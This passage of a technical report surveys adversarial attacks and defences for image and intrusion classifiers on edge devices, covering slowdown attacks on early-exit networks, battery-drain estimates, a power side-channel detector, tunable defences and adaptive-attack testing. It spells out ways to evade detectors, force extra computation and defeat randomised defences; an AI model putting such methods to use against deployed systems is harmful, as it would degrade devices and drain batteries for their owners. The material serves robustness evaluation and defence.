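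Every exit in an early-exit network needs adversarial training. When Hu and colleagues trained the network only on attacks against its final exit, its accuracy was 42.7% against those attacks but 5.6% against attacks on the second exit. Their best method makes a separate attack for each exit and trains on the one that does the most damage on average across all the exits. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. For the early-exit networks, robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy across all the attack types tried.

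| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, adversarially trained | 83.6% | 42.3% | 79.4 million |
| ResNet-38 with early exits | 83.8% | 43.3% | 57.8 million |
| MobileNetV2, adversarially trained | 84.4% | 46.9% | 86.9 million |
| MobileNetV2 with early exits | 84.9% | 47.0% | 60.8 million |
| ResNet-38 compressed with ATMC | 83.8% | 43.0% | 56.8 million |

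Early exits cut computation by 27% for ResNet-38 and 30% for MobileNetV2. The gains in accuracy and robustness are small, and most are within the margin of error of about one point for 10,000 test images, so the safer conclusion is that early exits did not lower either. The robust accuracy figures may also be too high, because Hu and colleagues used the lowest score from any one attack instead of counting an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

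The last row of the table weakens the case for the dynamic approach. ATMC, which compresses a network and makes it robust at the same time, produces a fixed model that matches the early-exit network to within 0.3 points with slightly less computation. The early-exit network did beat a simpler fixed baseline, made by pruning a network and then training it on adversarial examples, by more than two points of robust accuracy with a similar amount of computation.

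Robust training also reduces the computation that early exits save. Without robust training, the ResNet-38 with early exits needed an average of 29.4 million operations, 63% fewer than the full network. After robust training, more images had to go through more layers before the network's confidence was high enough to exit.

### Slowdown attacks

If easy images take less computation than hard ones, an attacker can try to make every image hard. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* that this works on early-exit networks. They measured a network's efficacy, a score that is near 1 when most images exit very early and 0 when none do.

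Ordinary attacks usually do not slow these networks down. A version of PGD aimed at all the exits cut the accuracy of an early-exit MobileNet from 87% to 3%, but efficacy rose from 0.83 to 0.93 because the wrong predictions had high enough confidence to trigger early exits. To cause delay, an attack has to lower the confidence at the exits. DeepSloth, a slowdown attack designed by Hong and colleagues, does this and reduced efficacy by 90–100% with a max-norm budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. A single perturbation applied to many images reduced it by 5–45%. The attack also worked in some tests where the attacker did not know the victim's network.

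The delay is worse when the network is split between a device and a server. In one test, the device ran the first part and sent only difficult images to the cloud. The attack forced it to send 96% of CIFAR-10 images and nearly all images in a harder dataset, Tiny ImageNet. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average time rose from 0.5 ms to about 11 ms for CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 ms to about 11 ms for Tiny ImageNet. These are slowdowns of about 22-fold and 1.5-fold. The original paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times instead compares the delay with the roughly 2 ms that the attacker spends on each image. If many cameras share the server, an attack on a few of them may also delay the rest.

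Networks that skip layers have the same weakness. A survey by Gu and colleagues describes attacks on networks that skip layers or use fewer channels for easy images, and some of these attacks restored all the computation that the design had saved. QuantAttack targets networks that choose their precision according to the input and forces them to use more bits. Fixed image classifiers are much less affected by this kind of attack. In one study, specially made inputs raised their energy use by about 3% at most.

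LeapNet could be vulnerable too, because its decision network uses the image to set the probability of running each block. A perturbation that pushed every probability close to 1 would make the device run all eight blocks. This would remove the randomness and raise the time on the Orin to about 11.9 ms, longer than the undefended network takes. The tests of LeapNet measured accuracy under attack but did not include attacks on its speed.

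### DDAS and the battery

*Dynamic Deep Neural Network Adversarial Attacks for Edge-based IoT Devices* (Ayyat, Nukavarapu and Nadeem, 2022) presents DDAS, a slowdown attack designed for battery-powered devices. It relies on malware on the device that can alter the camera's pictures before they reach the classifier. The attacker needs the output probabilities at every exit only while preparing the attack.

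The target was a network with three exits, trained on CIFAR-10. Normally 59% of images left at the first exit and 13% reached the last. The most aggressive version of the attack reduced the share leaving at the first exit to 19%, raised the share reaching the last to 47%, and lowered accuracy from 88% to 45%. A version aimed only at the first exit raised the average running time by 26%. Carlini–Wagner, a standard attack on accuracy, made the network about 21% faster, consistent with Hong and colleagues' findings.

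An attacker who wants to drain a battery unnoticed would prefer not to change the labels, since a sudden fall in accuracy might lead the owner to investigate. A gentler version of DDAS kept accuracy at 72%, but only 32% of images reached the last exit. It seems hard to make this network much slower without making it noticeably less accurate. All the tests ran on a desktop computer with a large graphics card, so they show increases in computation and running time but do not measure battery drain.

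Ayyat and colleagues also retrained the network on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They trained a new attack against the network after each round, which is a much more convincing test than reusing the old one.

| Rounds of retraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images reaching the last exit, clean | Images reaching the last exit, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 45% | 13% | 47% |
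| 1 | 85% | 62% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 84% | 68% | 15% | 37% |
| 3 | 83% | 72% | 21% | 33% |
| 4 | 83% | 73% | 19% | 29% |

Retraining helped a lot at first, but the gains then levelled off. It lowered clean accuracy by five points and sent more clean images to the last exit, which reduced the time saving even without an attack. Hong and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training gave only limited protection from slowdowns. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, which tested early exits in language models, found adversarial training ineffective and reported that more complex exit rules were easier to attack.

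### Limiting the extra work

An early-exit network can never run more than all its layers on an image. If the device can run the whole network within its deadline, a slowdown attack on a single device wastes energy but does not make it miss the deadline. The safest approach is therefore to choose a network whose full running time fits the deadline, and to rely on early exits only to save power.

An attacker can waste more energy when a design normally saves more computation, and the ResNet-38 results allow an estimate of the loss. The extra exits add less than 2% to the full network's 79.4 million operations, so the worst case is about 81 million. The robust version averages 57.8 million, so an attacker can raise its computation by at most 40%. If inference uses nearly all the power, a battery that normally lasts ten days would then last about seven. The version without robust training averages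 29.4 million, so its worst case is 2.8 times the average, and a battery that normally lasts ten days would last less than four.

A device that cannot run the full network on every image needs a firm limit on computation. Gu and colleagues recommend limiting what enters a computationally demanding stage, because limiting its outputs does not reduce the work already done. A camera might let ten images a second go past the middle exit and use that exit's answer for the rest. An attacker could then use up the allowance, leaving difficult but legitimate images with less accurate labels, so robustness tests should include the network with its later exits switched off.

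## Detecting attacks and adjusting accuracy against robustness

A device can use an accurate but less robust model for most inputs and switch to a more robust setting when it finds signs of an attack. It needs a detector that estimates whether an input is adversarial and a control that trades some accuracy on clean inputs for more accuracy under attack. fMTD detects attacks from disagreement among its forks. The systems below use signals that take less computation, such as a chip's power use or the features of the input.

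### What a detector can gain

Consider an invented device with two modes. Mode A labels 95% of clean inputs and 5% of attacked inputs correctly. Mode B uses an adversarially trained network and scores 85% and 50%. If the device has to stay in one mode, B is more accurate overall when

$$0.45\,\alpha > 0.10\,(1-\alpha),$$

or once the attack share $\alpha$ exceeds 18%.

Now add a detector that flags a share $d$ of attacks and a share $f$ of clean inputs, and use mode B only for flagged inputs. If the detector's errors are independent of the classifier's, the two accuracies are

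$$\text{clean} = 0.95\,(1-f) + 0.85\,f, \qquad \text{attacked} = 0.50\,d + 0.05\,(1-d).$$

If the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, the device correctly classifies 94.5% of clean inputs and 45.5% of attacked ones, close to the accuracy of the better mode in each case. But if the attacker finds perturbations that cut the detection rate to 20%, accuracy on attacked inputs falls to 14%.

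| Device | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Beats both single modes when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A only | 95% | 5% | – |
| Mode B only | 85% | 50% | – |
| Switching, 90% detection | 94.5% | 45.5% | 1.2% to 68% |
| Switching, 20% detection | 94.5% | 14% | 5.3% to 21% |

A detector is useful only to the extent that $d$ exceeds $f$, so even the weakened detector is better than switching at random. A device that used mode B for a random 5% of inputs would have the same clean accuracy but only 7.25% attacked accuracy.

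In practice, the classifier's and detector's errors are unlikely to be independent, because images that are hard to classify may also be hard for the detector. If mode B would have correctly labelled all of the 10% of attacks that the detector misses, accuracy under attack could be as low as 40%. An engineer should therefore measure accuracy from the complete system's final labels instead of multiplying rates from separate tests.

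Detection also can't make the device much more robust than mode B. An attacker who can fool mode B may not mind triggering the detector, since that only switches the device to the model the attack was made for. The detector's benefit is better clean accuracy, so it makes sense to start with the most robust mode B that fits the device.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 4%. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 3,996 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only about 2% of the alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

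$$\frac{\alpha d}{\alpha d + (1-\alpha) f}.$$

To make half of the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the device does after one. A 4% false-alarm rate, the same as fMTD's on road signs, is far too high if each alarm stops a car or calls an operator. If an alarm only switches the invented device to mode B for one image, the same rate lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

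Even that may be too much when attacks are rare. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, the detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points through mistakes on clean inputs and raises it by 0.04 points on attacked ones. It is worth using only if a mistake caused by an attacker does at least 12 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be true of a fake stop sign, but probably isn't for most doorbell cameras.

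### Reading a chip's power use

A processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is handling. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses this variation to detect adversarial inputs on microcontrollers. The method is intended for a company that builds a supplier's locked model into its product and cannot see the weights. The company can still measure power use by putting a small resistor in the power line and reading the voltage across it.

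The method works separately for each class:

1. Before deployment, the company runs about 100 clean inputs from the class and records the power use during the network's final layer.
2. A filter keeps only the part of each recording near 26.25 MHz, where the chip's activity shows up consistently.
3. The company picks one recording at random as a template and measures how strongly each of the others correlates with it. These correlations give the normal range for the class.
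4. In use, the detector records one trace per input and correlates it with the template for the class that the model predicted. It raises an alarm if the correlation is too far from the normal range.

Paul and Zuzak chose the final layer because it separated clean and adversarial inputs most clearly. They tested networks that classify handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken keywords on two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC and an STM32L562RE. They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, using max-norm budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, and with several versions of Carlini–Wagner. Across 318,400 clean and adversarial inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms.

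The alarm depends on a t-test, a standard check of whether a difference is too large to be chance:

$$t = \frac{\bar S - s}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the new correlation, and $\bar S$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean ones. AdvScan raises an alarm if a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The meaning of $n$ is important here. If $n$ is the number of clean recordings, about 100, the test would flag anything more than 0.47 standard deviations from the mean, or roughly 64% of clean inputs. The absence of false alarms fits $n = 1$, which puts the cutoff at about 4.7 standard deviations, so anyone rebuilding AdvScan should use that.

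If one clean input in 100,000 set off an alarm by chance, a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce about 26 false alarms a day. The real number could be much higher or lower, because 100 recordings are too few to estimate reliably how often values fall 4.7 standard deviations from the mean.

### What AdvScan costs to run

AdvScan takes about 1.65 ms to process a trace. If the microcontroller does this itself, the label is ready about 2.6 ms after the input arrives. Sending the 10 KB trace to a second chip instead raises the total to between 12.6 ms over a fast link and 871 ms over a slow one. Paul and Zuzak calculated these transfer times from the link speeds. The device can hold back each label until the check finishes, or release it at once and raise any alarm afterwards.

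Two details of the on-chip version need checking. The total assumes that the model runs in 0.96 ms, which is far too fast for the CIFAR-10 network on such a chip. In tests by Huckelberry and colleagues, a similar board took about 245 ms per CIFAR-10 image. The 0.96 ms probably refers to a much smaller network or to the final layer alone. The chips' built-in converters also take only about 5 million samples a second, while recording a 26.25 MHz signal directly requires more than 52 million. The external converter takes 105 million. A slow converter can still record a distorted, lower-frequency copy of the signal, but the detection rate could differ, and Paul and Zuzak don't report separate rates for the two converters.

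Power use also drifts as a chip ages or changes temperature, so the company has to repeat the recordings from time to time, as well as whenever the model changes. A ten-class network needs about 1,000 recordings each time, which makes AdvScan a poor match for Sardino, where the device replaces its networks on every frame.

### An attacker who knows about AdvScan

Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knew the detector and its threshold. The attacker started with a strong perturbation and weakened it until the alarm stopped. In 500 runs, every perturbation weak enough to avoid an alarm was too weak to change the label.

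This is a limited test because the attacker changed only the strength of the perturbation. A better attack would choose its direction to suit the detector. AdvScan records only the final layer, so the attacker can try to give that layer the same input as a clean image of the target class:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\| h(x+\delta) - h(x_t) \big\|_2 .$$

Here $h$ gives the values entering the final layer and $x_t$ is a clean image from the class the attacker wants. If the values match exactly, the chip does the same arithmetic in that layer for both images, and its power use should be the same apart from noise. The attacker needs the model's weights or a good substitute, but no power measurements. A close match may not exist within a small budget, so the test would have to establish whether one does.

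The evidence that adversarial inputs cause abnormal activity is also weaker than it looks. Paul and Zuzak showed that when a perturbation made the classifier read images of the digit 0 as 6s, the final-layer values were far from those of clean 0s. Clean 6s would also be far from clean 0s, so this difference does not show that the activity is abnormal. The perturbed images should be compared with clean 6s, which Paul and Zuzak did for power use but not for the final-layer values.

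### What near-perfect detection would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to judge very high detection rates. He proves that a detector robust at budget $\varepsilon$ can be used to build a classifier equally robust at $\varepsilon/2$. A detector is robust in this sense if it accepts and correctly labels the clean input, and flags or correctly labels every perturbed version within $\varepsilon$.

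The classifier first runs the detector. If there is no alarm, it outputs the label. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the one it received until it finds one that raises no alarm, and outputs that input's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search always finds an unflagged image, because the clean image is itself unflagged and within the search range. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from the attacked image, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ from the clean one. A robust detector correctly labels every unflagged image within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image, so the classifier's answer is correct.

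The search would take far too long to run on a real network. Tramèr argues that the result is still useful, because researchers don't know how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers more robust, and a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than computing time does. A claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255. When he applied this test to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Later work had already broken many of these detectors.

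The same test casts doubt on AdvScan. If it detected every attack up to a budget of 0.1, there would be a classifier that is robust at 0.05, or about 13/255, with nearly the clean accuracy of a ResNet-20, which is typically about 90%. The best network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% at the smaller budget of 8/255, with more than a thousand times as many parameters as a ResNet-20. AdvScan's measured rates may well be correct for the attacks it was tested on, but it is much more likely that other attacks can get past it than that it detects them all.

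### Choosing a defence for each input

A detector gives a yes-or-no answer, but a device may have many defences to choose from. In *DYNAMITE*, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to pick one of nine defences for each input. Their classifiers detect intrusions, so the inputs are records of network traffic and the labels are "normal" or a type of intrusion. The attacker changes a record's features to hide an intrusion.

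To train the selector, the team made adversarial records with six attacks and ran all nine defences on them. They labelled each record with the defence that did best on it. A set of decision trees learned to predict this label from the record's features, such as its traffic statistics. At run time, the selector uses only these features and doesn't need to identify the attack.

*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) extends the system to ten defences, nine attacks and four datasets. Finding the best defence for each training record is slow, so SAGE does this only for the records likely to improve the selector most. On one dataset, 1% of the records was enough for the best result.

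The table shows SAGE's results averaged over the attacks. The macro F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for each type of traffic, so rare types count as much as common ones. The last column is an upper limit from picking the best defence for each record in hindsight.

| Dataset | No defence | Best fixed defence | SAGE | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.8% | 76.2% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
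| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.2% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 83.3% |
| X-IIoTID | 18.0% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 95.9% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.6% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% |

SAGE also beat the best fixed defence by 3 to 6 points on clean traffic in all four datasets. DYNAMITE led by about 8 points under attack on each of its two datasets.

These gains are useful but much smaller than SAGE's headline figure, an average improvement of 201% over the best fixed defence. That figure comes from WUSTL-IIoT, where SAGE did worse than the fixed defence on five of the nine attacks. It is the average of the nine percentage changes, and it is high mainly because of DeepFool, on which the fixed defence scored 2.13% and SAGE scored 40.47%, an improvement of 1,800%. The average score across the nine attacks rose by only 1.9 points.

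Chen and colleagues' scoring method is also a problem. They average the defences' F1 scores, weighted by the number of records the selector sent to each. This average generally differs from the F1 score of the system's final labels, which is what a user would experience. The training and test sets also seem to contain the same traffic records, perturbed at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for training and at other strengths for testing. If so, the selector was trained on a version of each test record.

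The selector depends heavily on having been trained on the type of attack it faces. Leaving DeepFool out of training cut SAGE's score against that attack on WUSTL-IIoT from 36.24% to 0.99%. Leaving out CaFA, another attack, lowered the score against it on Edge-IIoTset from 70.51% to 31.13%. The average over all nine attacks fell much less, because the selector still recognised the others. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and can choose one that the defender has not seen.

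Neither paper tests an attack on the selector. An attacker who knew the decision trees could look for a change that hides the intrusion and also sends the record to a weak defence. The hindsight column shows that at least one defence often classifies a record correctly, so choosing the wrong one can cause an avoidable error.

SAGE takes 0.85 to 1.01 ms per record and DYNAMITE 0.67 to 0.84 ms, compared with more than 2 ms for the best fixed defence. Choosing a defence and then running it should take longer than running one alone, so the shorter times probably cover only the choice. A realistic total would be around 3 ms on a server with an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. An edge device would probably take longer, and it would also have to store all the defences. The systems might suit a network gateway, but the team has not timed them on one.

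### FLOAT's adjustable noise

A device without room for ten models can adjust a single one. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, do this by adding noise to the weights. Their method, FLOAT, replaces the weights $\theta$ of each layer with

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \lambda\, s\, \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise with the same spread as the weights and $s$ is a scale that the network learns for each layer. The control $\lambda$ is 0 for normal use and 1 for caution. In training, half of each batch consists of clean images with $\lambda = 0$, and the other half of PGD examples with $\lambda = 1$. The network also keeps two sets of batch-normalisation values, which rescale the numbers between layers, because clean and attacked images produce different ranges.

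On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 with FLOAT has 94.83% clean accuracy and 22.52% robust accuracy at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$, clean accuracy falls to 89.1% and robust accuracy rises to 56.71%. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD attacks at 8/255. By the same calculation as for the invented device, the cautious setting ($\lambda = 1$) is more accurate overall once about 14% of inputs are attacks.

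The device can also use values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but robustness drops sharply where the device switches from one set of batch-normalisation values to the other. Adjusting $\lambda$ in FLOAT is therefore close to choosing between two settings.

The memory cost is small. At one byte per weight, the network takes 21.28 MB, compared with 31.4 MB for an earlier method that adds extra layers. A pruned version with half the channels and about a fifth of the weights loses little:

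| Version | Weights kept | Normal: clean / robust | Cautious: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 94.83% / 22.52% | 89.1% / 56.71% |
| Half the channels, pruned | 21% | 94.26% / 19.1% | 88.9% / 55.44% |
| Scattered weights pruned | 10% | 94.12% / 18.7% | 88.6% / 55.92% |

The pruned networks should fit in the Himax chip's 16 MB of flash, but the full one would not. Adding the noise takes less than 2% extra computation, excluding the generation of random numbers, which could matter on a microcontroller that needs 21 million new ones for each image.

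Kundu and colleagues also tested FLOAT against a version of AutoAttack made for randomised defences, which is a fairer test than ordinary PGD, and report that FLOAT still did better than fixed adversarially trained networks. They leave the choice of $\lambda$ to the user. A designer who wanted AdvScan to set $\lambda$ would have to allow time for two runs of the network, because AdvScan raises the alarm only after the network has processed the image once.

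### RBF-CNN's noise level

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, add the noise to the image instead. Their RBF-CNN first rebuilds each image from a small set of 3-by-3-pixel templates. For CIFAR-10, it learns 232 templates from clean training images. It replaces each patch of a new image with a weighted average of all the templates, giving the closest ones the most weight. Two patches that differ by a small perturbation should get similar weights and so produce similar results.

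The control, $\beta_2$, adds noise to the templates. At zero, the network uses template $j$ exactly as learned. At higher values, it uses a random variation,

$$\tilde z_j \sim \mathcal N(\mu_j,\; \sigma_j\beta_2 I),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the template and $\sigma_j$ describes how much the patches that match it vary. The network processes each image ten times and averages the outputs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

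| Noise level | Clean | PGD, ignoring the noise | Carlini–Wagner, ignoring the noise | Attack that averages over the noise | PGD transferred from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 51.1% | 20.9% | – | 86.6% |
| 1.5 | 87.2% | 59.4% | 44.3% | 50.6% | 85.1% |
| 1.75 | 85.1% | 60.0% | 46.2% | 49.8% | 81.8% |

Raising the noise from 0 to 1.75 lowers clean accuracy by 4.1 points and seems to raise accuracy under PGD by 8.9 points. But an attack that accounts for the noise by averaging over 50 random draws reduces accuracy to 49.8%, slightly below the 51.1% without noise. The noise control therefore appears to lower clean accuracy without improving robustness to PGD-style attacks.

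The Carlini–Wagner results are more encouraging, since accuracy rises from 20.9% to 46.2%. However, the attack did not account for the noise, so some of this gain could disappear in the same way. Nandy and colleagues would need to run Carlini–Wagner with averaging to find out how much of it would remain. Against attacks transferred from an ordinary network, more noise only lowers accuracy, as it does on clean inputs.

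The cautious setting also takes more computation. With noise, the device needs all ten runs instead of one, because the runs no longer all give the same answer. A network that takes 5 ms per image could therefore take up to 50 ms, longer than a 33 ms frame. A graphics processor can do the runs together and lose less time.

### Changing the filters for each input

FLOAT and RBF-CNN need a decision from outside the network about when to favour robustness over accuracy. Wei, Zhao and Li (2023) build that decision into the network in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*. They noticed that the average weight varies much more from filter to filter in ordinary networks than in robust ones, and argue that one fixed set of weights therefore cannot suit both clean and attacked images.

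Their AW-Net has two parts, each based on a ResNet-18. A router processes the image and estimates the probability that it is clean. It also outputs a multiplier for each filter in the main network,

$$\omega = \big[\tanh(W\psi) + 1\big]^{3},$$

where $\psi$ is the router's summary of the image and $W$ is a matrix it learns in training. The multipliers range from 0, which switches a filter off, to 8. AW-Net also has separate batch-normalisation values for clean and attacked images, and blends them according to the router's estimate.

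On CIFAR-10, AW-Net has 93.08% clean accuracy and 44.56% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A fixed WideResNet trained by the same method, with slightly more parameters, has 90.14% and 46.63%. AW-Net is therefore more accurate overall unless more than about 59% of inputs are attacks. It is still subject to the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and it loses more robustness on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AW-Net scores 63.32% on clean inputs and 8.61% under attack, compared with 47.00% and 18.64% for a fixed ResNet-34.

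The router is the obvious weak point, although it distinguished clean from attacked images almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.998 for FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. To test an attacker who knows the design, Wei and colleagues added AW-Net's training loss to the attack's objective. Accuracy was 54.07% under this attack, compared with 52.37% under ordinary PGD. An attacker would therefore use ordinary PGD, although Wei and colleagues take the result as evidence of robustness. A proper adaptive attack would push the router towards "clean" while fooling the resulting network, and would lower accuracy at least as much as PGD.

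The filter multipliers may also be more complicated than necessary. The team built a simpler system in which a similar detector chooses between an ordinary MobileNetV2 and a robust ResNet-18. Its accuracy was 93.30% on clean inputs and 50.11% under PGD, compared with 93.08% and 52.37% for AW-Net. An engineer could build it from existing models. Each system needs about 26 MB at one byte per parameter, which is too large for the microcontrollers in this report and better suited to a Raspberry Pi or a Jetson.

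### Mixing two networks without a detector

A device that can run an ordinary and a robust network on every image can combine their outputs directly. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) compares several ways to do this and finds that averaging the probabilities works best:

$$p(x) = (1-w)\,g(x) + w\,h(x),$$

where $g$ is the ordinary network, $h$ is the robust one and $w$ is a fixed weight. The mixture can have high clean accuracy with very little loss of robustness.

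For example, suppose the robust network has weight $w = 0.6$ in the mixture and gives an attacked image a 90% probability of "cat", which contributes 0.54 to "cat". Even if the attacker makes the ordinary network completely certain of "dog", "dog" gets at most 0.40 from that network and 0.06 from the robust one, a total of 0.46, so the mixture still predicts "cat". When the robust network is unsure about a clean image, the ordinary network can decide the prediction. This works only if the robust network stays confident under attack, which an attacker will try to prevent.

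*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) adds a third network, the mixing network, that sets $w$ for each input. Training it is difficult because the robust network is more accurate on images it was trained on. One ResNet-18 correctly labelled 93.01% of attacked training images but only 45.55% of attacked test images. A mixing network trained only for correct labels could therefore learn to rely too much on the robust network, so the method also trains it to detect attacked images.

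The fixed mixture is a good static baseline for any defence in this section, because it has no detector to fool and takes the same time for every image. Its main drawback is that it runs two networks on every image. A switching system runs a detector and usually one classifier, so it saves time only if the detector is faster than the second network. AW-Net's router would save little time because it is a ResNet-18.

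### Triggering the cautious mode on purpose

An attacker can cause trouble by setting off the detector, which is often easier than fooling the classifier because an obvious perturbation is enough. The effect depends on how the device responds.

If an alarm affects only the image that caused it, other images keep their normal accuracy. But if the device withholds labels for flagged images, an attacker can hide a stop sign by adding any pattern that reliably triggers the alarm, even one that doesn't look like another sign. A car would be safer labelling flagged images with the cautious model than ignoring them.

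If an alarm changes the mode for a set period, one adversarial image lowers accuracy on the clean images that follow. Suppose the hypothetical device stays in mode B for a minute after each alarm. At 30 frames a second, one alarm lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 85% for 1,800 frames, which adds about 180 wrong labels. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would keep the device in mode B almost permanently, even without an attack.

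A steadier approach is to estimate the attack share from many inputs and switch only when it passes 18%. If the detector flags a share $q$ of recent inputs, the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{q - f}{d - f}.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the device switches to mode B when it flags about 20% of inputs. An attacker can trigger the switch by making about one input in six obviously adversarial.

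An attacker who can evade the detector can also keep the device in mode A. Suppose half of all inputs are attacks, but the attacker has cut the detection rate to 20%. The device flags 12.5% of inputs and, because its calculation still uses a 90% detection rate, estimates that about 9% are attacks. It stays in mode A and labels 50% of inputs correctly, whereas mode B would label 67.5% correctly.

Cautious modes that use more computation, such as RBF-CNN's ten runs per image, are also open to slowdown attacks. As with early exits, the device should be able to meet its deadline even when every input is processed in the slower mode, and its clean accuracy in that mode should be acceptable for long periods. An attacker who triggers false alarms can then at most reduce accuracy by the difference between the two modes and waste some power. If several cameras share a detector, the device can limit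 the damage further by keeping a separate estimate for each, so that a noisy poster in front of one camera does not change the mode of the others.

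## Testing a changing defence against an attacker who knows it

A dynamic defence can score well only because the tester used an attack meant for fixed models. Testers can avoid this by using an adaptive attack, which is built for the particular defence, but even an adaptive attack can be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences, most of which had already been tested with an adaptive attack, and got past all of them with attacks fitted more closely to each design.

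In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend asking which attack could defeat a design once it is final, then building that attack and trying hard to make it work. They allow a defence to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and the attacker cannot learn it by querying the device. A fresh random draw for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed random offset added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by comparing the output with the expected one.

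The tester should therefore know everything about the defence except the current random draw. Repeating the test with the draw revealed shows how much of the protection depends on keeping it secret, as the test of leaked Sardino ensembles did.

### Averaging over the random draws

If a device draws a new network, route or noise pattern for each image, a gradient computed on one draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation, the method that makes printed signs work from many angles, can average over the defence's draws instead. Let $f_r$ be the classifier that results from draw $r$. The attacker solves

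$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(f_r(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

and estimates the gradient at each PGD step from $k$ fresh draws:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked a defence that randomly sets some of a network's inner values to zero. The defence's designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. The paper used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps, and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. This lowered the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255).

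Another defence resized each photograph at random and padded it to a fixed size, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers' strongest attack optimised over a small, fixed set of these combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. But an attacker only has to sample a few combinations at each step, and doing so lowered accuracy to 0%.

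Ten draws are enough for some defences but not for others. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten because more brought no significant gain. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), going from one draw to five made transfer attacks much stronger, and ten added little. But in *DRIFT* (2025), robust accuracy at 8/255 fell by about 19 points between five draws and 20. Of that drop, 6.3 points came after ten draws, so stopping at ten would have overstated the defence's robustness by at least that much.

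The safest rule is to keep doubling the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling. A quicker check is to compare gradients from separate draws. If they have similar lengths and an average cosine similarity of $c$, the cosine similarity between $g_k$ and the true average gradient is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,c}{1+(k-1)\,c}}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, ten draws give 0.95, which is close to the right direction. With $c = 0.1$, ten draws give only 0.73, and it takes 100 draws to reach 0.96. The tester should measure $c$ late in the attack as well as on the original image, because the gradients may differ more by then.

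For a defence with few configurations, such as five precisions or LeapNet's 256 routes, the tester can calculate the average exactly.

The final score should use new draws, because a perturbation can overfit to the draws used to create it. *Obfuscated Gradients* also tested counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. This criterion favours the defence, yet the accuracy of the network with randomly zeroed values was still below 10% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

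### Steps with no useful gradient

Thresholds and majority votes block gradient attacks in the same way as rounding. The standard answer is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the blocking step with a smooth stand-in when calculating the gradient. If a step $g$ changes its input only slightly, as 8-bit rounding does, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

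$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{\,u=g(x)}.$$

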